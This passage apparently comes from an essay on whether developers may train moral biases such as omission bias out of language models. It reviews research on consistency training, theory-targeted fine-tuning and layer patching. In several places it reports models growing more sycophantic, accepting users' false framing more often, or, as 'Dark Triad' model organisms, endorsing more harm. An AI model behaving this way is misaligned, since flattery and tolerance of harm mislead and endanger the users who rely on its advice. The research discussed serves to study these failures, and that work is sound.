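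For the third row, suppose that a hospital's software has preselected one of two treatments at random, that nobody has promised it to the patient, and that the patient would consent to either. A model that favours the preselected treatment is not following a principle from any of the five theories. The word "only" matters because a default can carry information or give someone a legitimate expectation, and the theories might then support favouring it.

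The fourth row concerns cases in which killing one person would save five. Utilitarians think it is wrong to do nothing in these cases. They might still leave an AI system's habit of restraint in place if the system often misjudges the facts (see the discussion of omission). Kantians, including those who permit diverting a trolley, allow someone to refuse to kill.

For contractualists, the one person has a reason to reject a principle that lets others kill him, and each of the five has a reason to reject a principle that leaves them to die. Contractualists disagree about whether the five have a stronger complaint because there are more of them. In virtue ethics, a good person is deeply reluctant to kill, but practical wisdom might sometimes require it, and there is no formula for telling when. Care ethics is mostly about people who depend on one another, and offers less guidance when everyone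 involved is a stranger.

Four of the theories allow parents to favour their own children, within limits. Utilitarians are divided between Godwin's strict impartiality and Mill's view that favouring those close to us usually does the most good.

All five theories are divided on favouring compatriots. Utilitarians can defend a division of labour in which each state looks after its own citizens, but the defence weakens when money would do far more good abroad. Kantians have to reconcile the equal dignity of all persons with the special obligations of people who live under the same laws. The contractualist answer depends largely on whether foreigners count among the people who could reasonably reject a principle. Virtue ethicists disagree about whether patriotism is a virtue, and care ethicists about whether millions of people who will never meet can have a caring relationship. The rule leaves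 the pattern uncorrected because no theory clearly condemns it, even though none clearly defends it.

The theories in the table agree about race only when the pattern is described narrowly, as giving someone's interests extra weight because of their race. Sunstein observes that people who agree that the government may not discriminate by race can still disagree about affirmative action. A model that advises a university to consider race to offset past disadvantage might fail a test that swaps the applicants' races, just as a racist model would. If the developer calls both patterns "racial bias", the agreement in the table will seem to justify a correction that many people would dispute.

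### Who decides which theories count

The common-ground rule corrects only what every theory on the list condemns, so the result depends on which theories the developer includes. If the developer adds a theory of racial supremacy, the last row of the table no longer qualifies for correction. The rule would impose utilitarianism if that were the only theory on the list.

Political philosophers who want principles to be justifiable to everyone have the same difficulty, and nearly all of them leave some people out. Rawls required justification only to reasonable people, who will propose and keep to fair terms of cooperation and who accept that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. A racist who rejects equal terms therefore can't veto a principle, but critics reply that this definition of "reasonable" already contains much of liberal morality. Gerald Gaus proposed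 a more inclusive standard, based on what people would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own commitments. His standard admits more outlooks, but that makes it less clear that everyone included would agree on anything.

The table's list is also narrow because all five theories come from Western philosophy. Gabriel mentions Ubuntu, a philosophical tradition in sub-Saharan Africa that centres on relationships between people. Adding Ubuntu could change the result only for the four patterns that all five theories condemn, because the other three already fail the test. It would block the correction of any of those four that it defended or had no settled view on.

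This suggests that the best reply to the objection is for a developer to publish its list of theories and check which corrections would still be justified if other serious theories were added. Any moral tradition that gives reasons for its verdicts would presumably reject preferring an option merely because it is listed first. Correcting racial favouritism is less secure, because it is justified this way only if the developer excludes theories that deny people equal standing. Excluding them is a moral judgment, though people who disagree about almost everything else in ethics can share it.

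Someone must also decide how much dissent makes a theory "divided". Douglas considered a strict Kantian view on which no change in a person's emotions could improve their motives. He said he could not answer it adequately, but set it aside because he doubted many people would accept its account of the will. This is sensible, but it lets a view's popularity affect whether it can block a correction.

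### Agreement for different reasons

Even if the list is settled and every theory on it condemns a pattern, the theories may condemn it for different reasons. Some philosophers think this undermines the agreement. Jürgen Habermas, for example, held that a genuine consensus requires everyone to be convinced by the same reasons. Defenders of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the convergence view think it is enough that each person has a sufficient reason, even if nobody else accepts it.

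Agreement among moral theories is enough to decide whether to correct a pattern in a particular case. It doesn't settle what the model should do in new cases, because how far a correction should extend depends on the reason for it. Utilitarians and Kantians can all agree to train a model not to put white patients first and still expect different advice from it about university admissions. A utilitarian might support affirmative action if it made people better off overall. A Kantian might object to any policy that classifies applicants by race, or might support one that repairs an earlier denial of equal respect.

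Sunstein's remedy is to agree on particular outcomes and avoid explanations more general than the case requires. A developer can do something similar by training only on cases where the theories agree, then testing cases where they disagree to see whether the model's answers have changed. But fine-tuning is often harder to confine to the case at hand than a judge's ruling, because it can change a model's answers to questions that weren't in the training, so the developer may take a position on affirmative action without writing a single example about it.

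Theories can also condemn the same pattern to different degrees. In the vaccination example, the weight *w* compares deaths caused by a vaccine with deaths from the disease. Suppose utilitarians accept only *w* = 1, the most cautious theory on the list accepts anything up to 3, and the model's *w* is 10. Every theory condemns a weight of 10, so the developer may reduce it, but only to 3, because reducing it further would favor the less cautious theories. If any theory on the list sets no upper limit, the developer may not reduce the weight at all.

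Favouring one's child needs a lower limit as well. Douglas argues that some love for one's family helps people to be moral, while too much makes them too partial. Each theory would then accept a range of weights for one's own child, and the rule would permit correction only when a model's weight fell outside all the ranges. It would permit correcting a model that advised a mother to let a stranger die to spare her son a minor disappointment, or one that advised her to ignore his hunger whenever a stranger was slightly hungrier. The table's "no" for this pattern therefore applies only to moderate favouritism.

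This handles differences of degree fairly well in principle, but few theories include numbers, and a developer who supplies them is interpreting the theories as well as reporting their verdicts.

### Serious wrongs that the rule protects

The most serious problem with the rule is that something can be very wrong even though respectable theories disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics' view that shared public reasons cannot settle some questions, including the treatment of animals and justice for future generations. A model might, for example, give the suffering of farm animals no weight. Classic utilitarians would condemn this because they think pain matters whoever feels it. Kantians, whose theory starts from the dignity of rational beings, disagree with one another about what people owe to animals. The rule would therefore leave the pattern uncorrected,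 and if the utilitarians are right, this would preserve a mistake about the suffering of billions of animals.

History gives another reason to worry about the common-ground rule. Aristotle, whose work much of virtue ethics draws on, defended slavery. Anyone who applied the rule when his view was respectable would have had to leave a defence of slavery uncorrected.

Defenders can reply that agreement changes. Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements are useful partly because they leave room for moral change, and points out that lawyers now widely accept a comparison between sex and race discrimination. A developer can revisit the list as opinion shifts, which makes the rule less rigid, but an uncorrected pattern can still harm people in the meantime.

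Another reply is that a lack of agreement does not entitle anyone to act on a private conviction. Philosophers who defend public reason suggest postponing the decision where possible, looking for a compromise, or even deciding at random. Postponement is reasonable for a judge who would otherwise create new law, but less attractive for a developer whose model is already giving the disputed advice to many people.

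The developer could also relax the rule and correct any pattern that at least one theory condemns and no theory requires. None of the five theories requires people to disregard animals' suffering, so the relaxed rule would allow that correction, which the original forbids. It would still protect favouritism towards one's own child to the extent that care ethics treats it as a duty. But it would also prohibit many things that other theories permit. If most theories allow people to spend their spare money on a holiday and one condemns it, the developer could train the model to advise against holidays. The most demanding theory would then govern every question that the others leave to personal choice, which is the kind of imposition the common-ground rule was meant to prevent.

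### Whether the rule passes its own test

A utilitarian who thinks a pattern causes great suffering will not see why Kantians should have a veto over correcting it. So the common-ground rule itself seems to be a contested moral position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls the corresponding problem in political philosophy the self-refutation objection. If every principle must be acceptable to all reasonable people, then this requirement must be too, but reasonable people disagree about it.

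One reply is that the rule applies to corrections of moral patterns, not to rules about how to make corrections. Gaus defended public reason in a similar way. Anyone who gives this reply must explain why the exemption is not arbitrary, since a utilitarian could claim the same exemption for a rule telling developers to maximise welfare.

A more promising reply is that adherents of each theory can support the rule for their own reasons. Kantians and contractualists may see it as a way of respecting people who disagree. A utilitarian may support it because developers make mistakes, a mistaken correction affects everyone who uses the model, and users may stop trusting a company that trains its models to promote a cause. But the utilitarian has reason to abandon the rule if a disputed correction would clearly do enough good, so the agreement would be closer to what Rawls calls a modus vivendi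 than to an overlapping consensus.

Even if a rule passes its own test, that is little evidence that the rule is correct. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a principle under which moral rules are valid only if one man, Albert, endorses them. The principle would be absurd even if Albert endorsed it and it therefore met its own requirement.

Defenders of the common-ground rule would do better to concede that it is a moral position on how people with power should act when others reasonably disagree, and to argue for it as one. The rule leaves open whether killing is worse than letting die and whether parents may favour their children, so someone who accepts it can still reject any of the five theories. That answers most of the critic's charge about an individual correction, provided the developer states the rule openly instead of presenting the results as fixing a technical fault.

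### Steadier verdicts without better ones

Even where every theory approves of a correction, training may not produce a model that gives better advice. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment that illustrates this. The researchers did not set out to apply the common-ground rule, but they took no position on which ethical theory is correct, and their training reduced a pattern that all the theories condemn.

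The researchers wanted to know whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgments. A larger model extracted 185 conflicts from four novels (*Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*) and described each in logical form. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. They paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, much like those in the table, to make 780 prompts.

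The model being trained was a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each prompt, it wrote eight answers that argued from the assigned framework. The same model then judged which argument was better overall in each of the 28 possible pairs, comparing each pair in both orders. If the result changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made answers like the winning ones more likely.

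The researchers tested the model before and after training on questions it had not seen.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Correct choices of a fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Replies to personal problems that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Disputes in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
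| Replies that gave indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |

The model became much less sensitive to option order and much more direct. It also used words such as "must" and "should" more often, whichever framework it was arguing from, so its style changed but it did not shift toward a particular theory. However, it became slightly less accurate at choosing morals for fables, and it accepted users' assumptions more often. It sided with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story about as often as before.

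De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may rely on whatever premise is easiest to find, which is often the one in the user's question. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found a similar combination without any training when they put four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Only 2.1 per cent of the original model's verdicts then changed with the order of the options, and it sided with the narrator in only 26.8 per cent of disputes. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of replies. It also described 32 of 587 fairly clear dilemmas as impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the examples.

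Training did not make the model steadier on every task. When the researchers asked it to judge which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training. A developer who tested only moral dilemmas would have seen the problem shrink and missed this increase.

The evidence is limited. The researchers trained one small model and ran each version of the training only once. The fall of 3.1 points on fables is modest, and the test accepts only one moral for each fable, although readers might reasonably draw others. The figures for framing came from the model's own scoring. Scoring by a larger model also showed that acceptance of users' framing had increased, but it put the original model's rate at 54.3 per cent, not 5.2 per cent, so only the direction of the change is reliable. Accepting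 a user's framing is also not always a mistake, since some users describe their problems accurately.

The results still show why the common-ground rule is an incomplete guide to training. A model can recommend the same bad option in either order, so removing sensitivity to order makes a model's position easier to identify but does not make it right. If a model more readily accepts a user's false account of a quarrel, every theory in the table gives a reason to object, because good advice under any of them depends on the facts.

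A developer could address this problem by applying the rule to the whole effect of the training, not just the target pattern. Douglas defined moral enhancement similarly, as a change that can reasonably be expected to give a person better future motives "taken in sum". The developer would ask whether the trained model is better than the original according to every theory. For the DeepMind model, the steadier verdicts would count in favour of the training and the greater readiness to accept users' assumptions would count against it, but the theories might differ on which matters more.

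## Choosing what to train towards, and checking what else changed

The common-ground rule can justify stopping a model from changing its advice when only an administrative default has changed, but it does not determine which advice the model should give. To give consistent advice, a model that recommends inaction in both versions of a dilemma has to recommend acting in at least one of them.

### Several ways to reach an omission rate of zero

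Gemma-3-12B had the highest omission rate of the models Lee and colleagues tested. Of the 218 paired dilemmas, it chose inaction both times in about 120, action both times in 2, and the same outcome both times in the other 96. Suppose a developer wants to bring the omission rate to zero and can change the answers to those 120 pairs in any way.

| What the model now does in the 120 pairs | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
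|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Favours the act in both versions | 0 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Opposes the act in both versions | 0 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Recommends intervening in both versions | 0 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

A model that always favours the act would have the injured deer put down, tell a struggling debtor to repay a rich relative, and tell a doctor to report a colleague who illegally gives medicine to poor patients. A model that always opposes the act would advise against all three. The two models would disagree about 120 dilemmas but get identical scores. The developer could also choose separately for each dilemma, which allows 2¹²⁰ different sets of answers, all with a consistency of 0.991.

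The last row looks good for a different reason. The rates count only pairs with two usable answers, so if the model declines to answer the 120 pairs, the developer divides by 98 instead of 218.

Any choice of outcome will meet an objection, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided their simulated perspectives. The utilitarian and the Kantian disagreed on 166 of the 218. None of these theories implies that one should always favour the act. A utilitarian might well want the deer put down and the medicine continued, and so favour the act in one case and oppose it in the other.

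The direction of training may also affect users' moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people interacted with a model set up to follow either deontological or utilitarian principles. Participants became more inclined toward the principles their model followed, with no significant change in their inclination toward the other set.

### Leaving the direction to the training

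A developer might try to avoid the choice by rewarding only agreement between the two versions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that makes a model respond similarly to related inputs without supplying the correct answers. The model still ends up with verdicts, even though the developer hasn't written any.

A small calculation shows where they come from. Let *p* be the probability that the model favours putting the deer down when the friend is waiting for instructions, and *q* the probability that it favours this when the friend is about to act. The model gets a reward of 1 if its two answers favour the same outcome and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is

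*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Increasing *p* changes this at the rate 2*q* − 1, and increasing *q* changes it at the rate 2*p* − 1. If training adjusts each probability in proportion to its rate, then *p* + *q* − 1 changes in proportion to 2(*p* + *q* − 1), so it keeps its sign and moves further from zero. The model ends up always favouring euthanasia if *p* + *q* started above 1, and always opposing it if the sum started below 1.

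A model with *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.95 shows a strong omission pattern, and this training would make it firmly support euthanasia. If *q* were 0.85 instead, the training would make it firmly oppose euthanasia. Real training adjusts a very large number of shared parameters and will not follow the formula exactly, but the formula shows how a slight initial leaning, perhaps an accident of wording, can become a settled moral position.

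Other methods start from one version of the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training that keeps a model stable between a "clean" prompt and a perturbed one, such as the same question with a misleading hint added. This works when one prompt is clean, but neither deer question is a distorted form of the other. If the developer treats the version with the waiting friend as clean and copies its answer across, all 120 of Gemma's pairs move to opposing the act, whereas treating the other version as clean moves all 120 to favouring it.

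The same ambiguity arises when a developer trains a model to act as it says it would. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model whose stated rule does not predict its behaviour can become consistent by changing its behaviour or relaxing the rule.

### Possible targets

A developer that wants to choose the direction deliberately needs a standard, and each candidate carries an assumption.

| Target | What the developer has to assume |
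|---|---|
| The rates at which people choose each outcome | The people surveyed judge these cases well |
| One theory's verdicts | The theory is right, and whoever writes down its verdicts has understood it |
| The base model's answers | Later training introduced the error |
| An even split between the outcomes | Each side of a dispute deserves an equal share, however good its arguments |
| Abstention | No advice is better than disputed advice |

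Human response rates look like the least partisan training target, but they are hard to define. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes what people consider right from what they are expected to do, and a developer would have to pick one. If people show an omission pattern, training a model to match their answers to each version of a dilemma separately will preserve it.

When people disagree, the split in their opinions also doesn't determine what a single model should say. Suppose 60 per cent of people would recommend an operation, however the question is worded. A model that always recommends it agrees with 60 per cent of them but makes opinion look unanimous. A model that recommends it at random 60 per cent of the time reproduces the split, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it chooses independently for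 each version of the question, it will also favour different outcomes in 48 per cent of pairs, which is the kind of inconsistency the developer wanted to remove.

Researchers who use models to simulate opinion surveys face a similar conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts that improved the match with individual respondents could worsen the match with the overall spread of opinion. At a setting that allowed little randomness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also gave almost the same answer each time they were asked about the same respondent.

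A model that matches people's judgments on one set of dilemmas may not match them on others. Sauter and Schirmer found that a model whose judgments resemble people's in the plain version of a dilemma does not necessarily respond as people do when the details change.

An even split has the same problem as random advice if the model draws an outcome separately for each version of a dilemma. If it draws once per dilemma, it will be consistent, but it will give each outcome half the weight even where four of the five theories agree. Abstention endorses neither outcome, but a family that gets no advice will probably go ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled and forgo it if it isn't. The results may therefore look much the same as when the advice favoured inaction.

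Researchers have trained models towards a particular ethical theory and have used base models as a standard, so there is some evidence about the effects of choosing either target.

### Rewarding one theory's verdicts

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in three separate runs, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They used the same 680 scenarios from which Lee and colleagues built their pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each scenario from each perspective and chose an action, and its choices served as the correct answers.

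During training, the model wrote four answers to each scenario and a program scored them. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action that matched the target theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. The best wrong answer therefore earned 1 point, less than a correct answer with none of the listed words, so the model could not score well on vocabulary alone. An unclear answer scored at most −1, the same as the worst wrong answer. The reward therefore discourages abstaining as well as choosing actions that fit rival theories.

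An and Du trained on 119 scenarios where the three perspectives disagreed and tested on 50 others. The alignment scores in each row of the table add up to about 1.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained towards utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained towards deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. The deontological run peaked halfway through and then declined, and the virtue run never rose above its starting score. A developer can evidently push a model towards a theory with little more than a hundred examples, and the effect extends to dilemmas that were not in the training data.

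The scores exaggerate the size of the change. An and Du calculate the share of choices that match each theory, *s*, and convert it into a score by dividing exp(*s*/τ) by the total of that quantity for all three theories. If the constant τ were 0.1, for example, shares of 60, 50 and 50 per cent would become scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Those are close to the scores before training, so the apparently strong initial preference for virtue ethics could be a difference of ten percentage points. The reported scores are also the best that each run reached on the test scenarios, which favours results that were high by chance.

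A more basic concern is that the training teaches Claude Sonnet 4's portrayal of utilitarianism, and a utilitarian philosopher might want some of the answers changed. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the answer labeled utilitarian is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, because the rule protecting wounded soldiers saves lives on both sides, and armies will not keep it for long if they make exceptions.

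The order of the options may matter too. In the evaluation data, the first-listed action matched the deontological label 74.7 per cent of the time and the utilitarian label 58.5 per cent. A model could therefore look more deontological by learning to prefer the first option. A developer repeating the experiment should swap the order of the options before concluding that the model has adopted a moral theory.

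### Training on a stated utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made the training target more explicit by writing it as a formula. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples for each of two characters, one self-interested and one "moral". All the examples came from a game in which one player chooses to cooperate or defect and the other sees that choice before responding.

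In one set of payoffs, two players who both cooperate get 81 points each, and two who both defect get 38 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The character is equally likely to move first or second. Two strategies are identical except that one responds to cooperation by cooperating and the other by defecting. *E* is the average number of points a strategy earns against opponents who cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment, and *M* is its average against an opponent using the same strategy.

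| Strategy | *E* | *M* | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
| Exploit cooperation | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |

The self-interested character maximises *E*, so it exploits. The moral character maximises (1 − κ)*E* + κ*M*, where κ is the weight it gives to what would happen if everyone did the same. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, so the moral character returns cooperation. They call this character Kantian, but both *E* and *M* count only the character's own points, and few Kantians would accept that as a full account of morality.

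Stating the target precisely did not guarantee that a model would reach it. The researchers estimated κ from the models' behaviour after training. It had risen from 0.05 to 0.41 in the moral model, fairly close to the target of 0.5, but it had also risen to 0.17 in the self-interested model, whose training examples assumed a κ of zero. The self-interested model also cooperated whenever it moved first, even when cooperating was unprofitable given its own stated expectations. Lu and colleagues suspect that the mixture of training examples was the cause.

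The models also changed in situations that have little to do with the game. Lu and colleagues asked the models to imagine travelling in a self-driving car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car programmed to save the most lives.

| Model | Travelling with a family member | Travelling with a coworker |
|---|---|---|
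| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| Self-interested | 20.0 | 87.5 |
| Moral | 65.9 | 67.0 |

Training the self-interested model on a game between strangers made it distinguish far more sharply between relatives and colleagues, which nobody had trained it to do. Lu and colleagues regard this as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But both scenarios put the model in the car, so pure self-interest gives it no reason to answer differently depending on who is with it. It also rated its chance of buying a car that protects its passengers at 0 with a family member on board, so concern for the relative is very unlikely to explain the change.

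Two tests that are more obvious choices would have missed this. In a simpler version of the dilemma, all three models called it moral to sacrifice the passenger in all 200 runs. On standard safety tests, the fine-tuned GPT-4o did better than the original on demographic bias, on resisting prompts designed to get round its safety training, and on avoiding needless refusals, and about as well on factual questions.

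### Using the base model as the standard

Suppose Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Most people say he killed them intentionally. If he instead knew that the gadget would have a benefit, and cared just as little, people are less inclined to say he caused the benefit intentionally. Philosophers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe.

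Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the effect as a bias and try to remove it. They gave three base models and their fine-tuned versions 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones, and asked them to rate how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the average rating for harms minus the average for benefits.

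| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with one layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier experiment with 22 people, the gap was 3.15.

The last column comes from a technique called layer patching, which involves no training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's numbers with the base model's, then ran the rest of the fine-tuned model as usual. They repeated this for every layer, and the table gives the smallest gap they found.

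The effect may not be an error. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. The philosopher Richard Holton explains the asymmetry by arguing that someone who knowingly breaks a norm does so intentionally, whereas a person can comply with a norm without being guided by it. On either account, people who rate Bill's two side effects differently may be using "intentionally" correctly, and a developer who removes the difference has taken a side in a dispute about intention.

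Raimondi and colleagues call the base model "unbiased" because its gap is small, but a model that picked numbers at random would have no gap either. The base version of Mistral rated harmful side effects only 3.6 out of 10 for intentionality on average, even though the agents in these scenarios knew what would happen. It may have been responding to very little in the scenarios. A gap of zero, like an omission rate of zero, also doesn't determine the model's verdict, since the model could call both side effects intentional or neither.

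The researchers checked the patched models on four general tests and reported only minor losses, averaging around 1 per cent. Some individual scores changed more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the patched Mistral scored 46.1 per cent, against 55.9 for the fine-tuned version and 42.6 for the base version. The patch therefore undid about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning on that test, but rises on two other tests nearly offset the loss in the average. The researchers did not report whether the patch changed any other moral judgments.

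### Steering between rules and consequences

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked inside models for something that corresponds more directly to the dispute between theories. Shi asked whether the action in each scenario was acceptable, with one version of the question citing a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and the other mentioning outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."). In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi found a direction in the internal numbers that distinguished the two kinds of question, and a separate direction that distinguished permissive from prohibitive answers.

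To steer a model, one adds a multiple of such a direction to its internal numbers while it is answering:

**h** ← **h** + α**v**

where **h** is the list of numbers at one layer, **v** is the direction and α sets the strength. In one of the models, Shi measured how far this moved the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In three of four groups of questions, the average shift was larger than its standard deviation, which is a large effect.

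The most relevant test used ten scenarios in which the rule-framed and consequence-framed questions had opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule-framed questions from four to seven. It did not change the answers to the consequence-framed questions, eight of which were correct. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of correct rule-framed answers after steering could be anywhere from 35 to 91 per cent.

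Shi avoids calling the two kinds of question deontological and utilitarian, because a model that distinguishes them has only recognised two ways of asking. This caution is justified, since on newly worded questions a keyword search identified the framing correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for the internal direction. On neutral prompts, the direction was not significantly related to the style of reasoning the model chose. Steering also made "acceptable" more likely across all four groups, so a developer who used it to make a model attend to consequences might mainly make it more permissive.

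### What prompting did to the omission pattern

None of these experiments tried to remove an omission pattern. Lee and colleagues tried to do so using four prompts and no training, and their results show that such attempts can easily overshoot. The table gives averages for their eight main models.

| Instruction | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
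| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, then answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

The two prompts that helped had the model reason before answering, while the two that made things worse asked for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tentative answer tends to be inaction, and that the model then finds reasons for it. Prompting the model to imagine the other version of a dilemma nearly doubled the omission rate, though some might have expected it to help.

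Even the successful prompts increased action bias as well as consistency. Thinking step by step lowered the average omission rate by 16 percentage points, but consistency rose by only 8 points, and the action bias rate rose by the other 8. Gemma-3-12B's omission rate fell further, from 0.550 to 0.096, and its action bias rate rose by about half that amount.

Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had originally chosen inaction twice. After thinking step by step, the models became consistent in 270 cases, chose inaction twice again in 174 and chose action twice in 73. Those 73 account for only about half of the overall rise in action bias, so the rest must have come mostly from dilemmas that the models had previously answered consistently. Measuring only the omission rate would miss such changes. When Llama-3.1-70B stated a principle first, its omission rate fell from 0.110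 to 0.014, which looks like a near-complete cure, but its consistency also fell, from 0.844 to 0.792.

The frame-consistent rate does not show whether a model came to favour the act or to oppose it. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B first answered "no" both to reporting the colleague who gives away medicine and to withdrawing a report. After thinking step by step, it favoured protecting the supply of medicine in both versions, on the grounds that the patients' immediate needs outweighed the law. The instruction to think step by step did not mention ethics, but the model still reached a disputed verdict.

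Training could divide the gains differently. Nobody can infer the division from these prompts, so a developer that trains against the pattern will have to measure how the gains are divided.

### What to measure before and after

The developer should run the same tests on the model before and after training, and count each outcome separately among the consistent pairs. For each dilemma on which a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree, it can record whose answer the model's matches. Lee and colleagues already calculate how closely each model's answers agree with each simulated perspective, correcting for chance agreement. If agreement with the utilitarian rises after training while agreement with the Kantian falls, the model has moved towards utilitarianism, whether or not it has become more consistent.

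Small tests will miss moderate shifts. A share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with the 50 disputed dilemmas in An and Du's test, and about 4 with the 166 dilemmas in Lee and colleagues' test that set the utilitarian against the Kantian. Tests also need to vary their wording, since Himmelreich cites evidence that formatting alone can change a model's answers by as much as 76 points.

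Dilemmas on which the theories agree are just as useful, because they help to distinguish a change of theory from a general tolerance of harm. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models to show antisocial traits and tested them on dilemmas of both kinds. Before fine-tuning, the models endorsed harmful actions in 49.6 per cent of cases where utilitarian and deontological principles conflict, and in 22.3 per cent of cases where both reject the harm. For models trained to be Machiavellian, the figures were 71.2 and 54.0 per cent. The increase was larger for the harms that both theories reject. A developer who looked only at the conflicts would have missed this and seen an apparent move towards utilitarianism.

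Taken together, these measurements separate changes that a single bias score would run together.

| Change after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Consistency rises, and the model sides with each theory about as often as before | The model has become steadier without adopting a theory |
| Consistency rises, and most of the new verdicts favour one theory | The training has moved the model towards that theory |
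| The model accepts more harm where theories conflict, but not where they agree | A move towards consequentialism |
| The model accepts more harm in both kinds of case | A greater tolerance of harm |
| Omission bias falls, action bias rises and consistency barely changes | A preference for action has replaced the preference for inaction |
| Fewer answers are usable | The model has learned to abstain |

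Some of the test cases should have no obvious connection to the training. For a model trained on inaction in medical dilemmas, these might include favouritism towards relatives, the treatment of animals, honesty and political questions. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) found that conditioning models on utilitarian views moved their political answers towards the economic right and social authoritarianism, which few utilitarians would have predicted from the theory. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a finding that training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree with users). Even training on factual material can change a model's values, as *VISA* (2026) found when a base model's values shifted sharply after such fine-tuning.

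A developer cannot predict where such side effects will appear from another team's results. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured them across many fine-tuned versions of two models. In many categories of behaviour, versions of the same model differed from one another by more than the average shift. The developer should therefore test the version it intends to release, and train several versions if it wants to know whether a side effect comes from the method or from chance.

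Later training can also undo the correction. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model given extra training in compassion for animals. It scored 60.2 per cent on a test of moral concern for animals, but its score fell to 35.7 per cent after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness. The same amount of training on computer code instead left the score at 65.2 per cent, not a significant change. On a broader test of moral reasoning in English, the helpfulness-trained model scored 25.5 points below the code-trained one, but the gap disappeared when Seawell and colleagues added questions in Malay and Hindi. A developer that corrects a moral pattern early in training has to repeat its checks after every later stage, in each language its users speak.

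## Whether correcting a pattern, or leaving it, breaks a commitment to neutrality

A developer who learns how much else can change during training may prefer to leave the omission pattern alone. This seems modest because the developer makes no ruling on ethics and users keep the model they already have, but how modest it is depends partly on where the pattern came from.

### Where the pattern comes from

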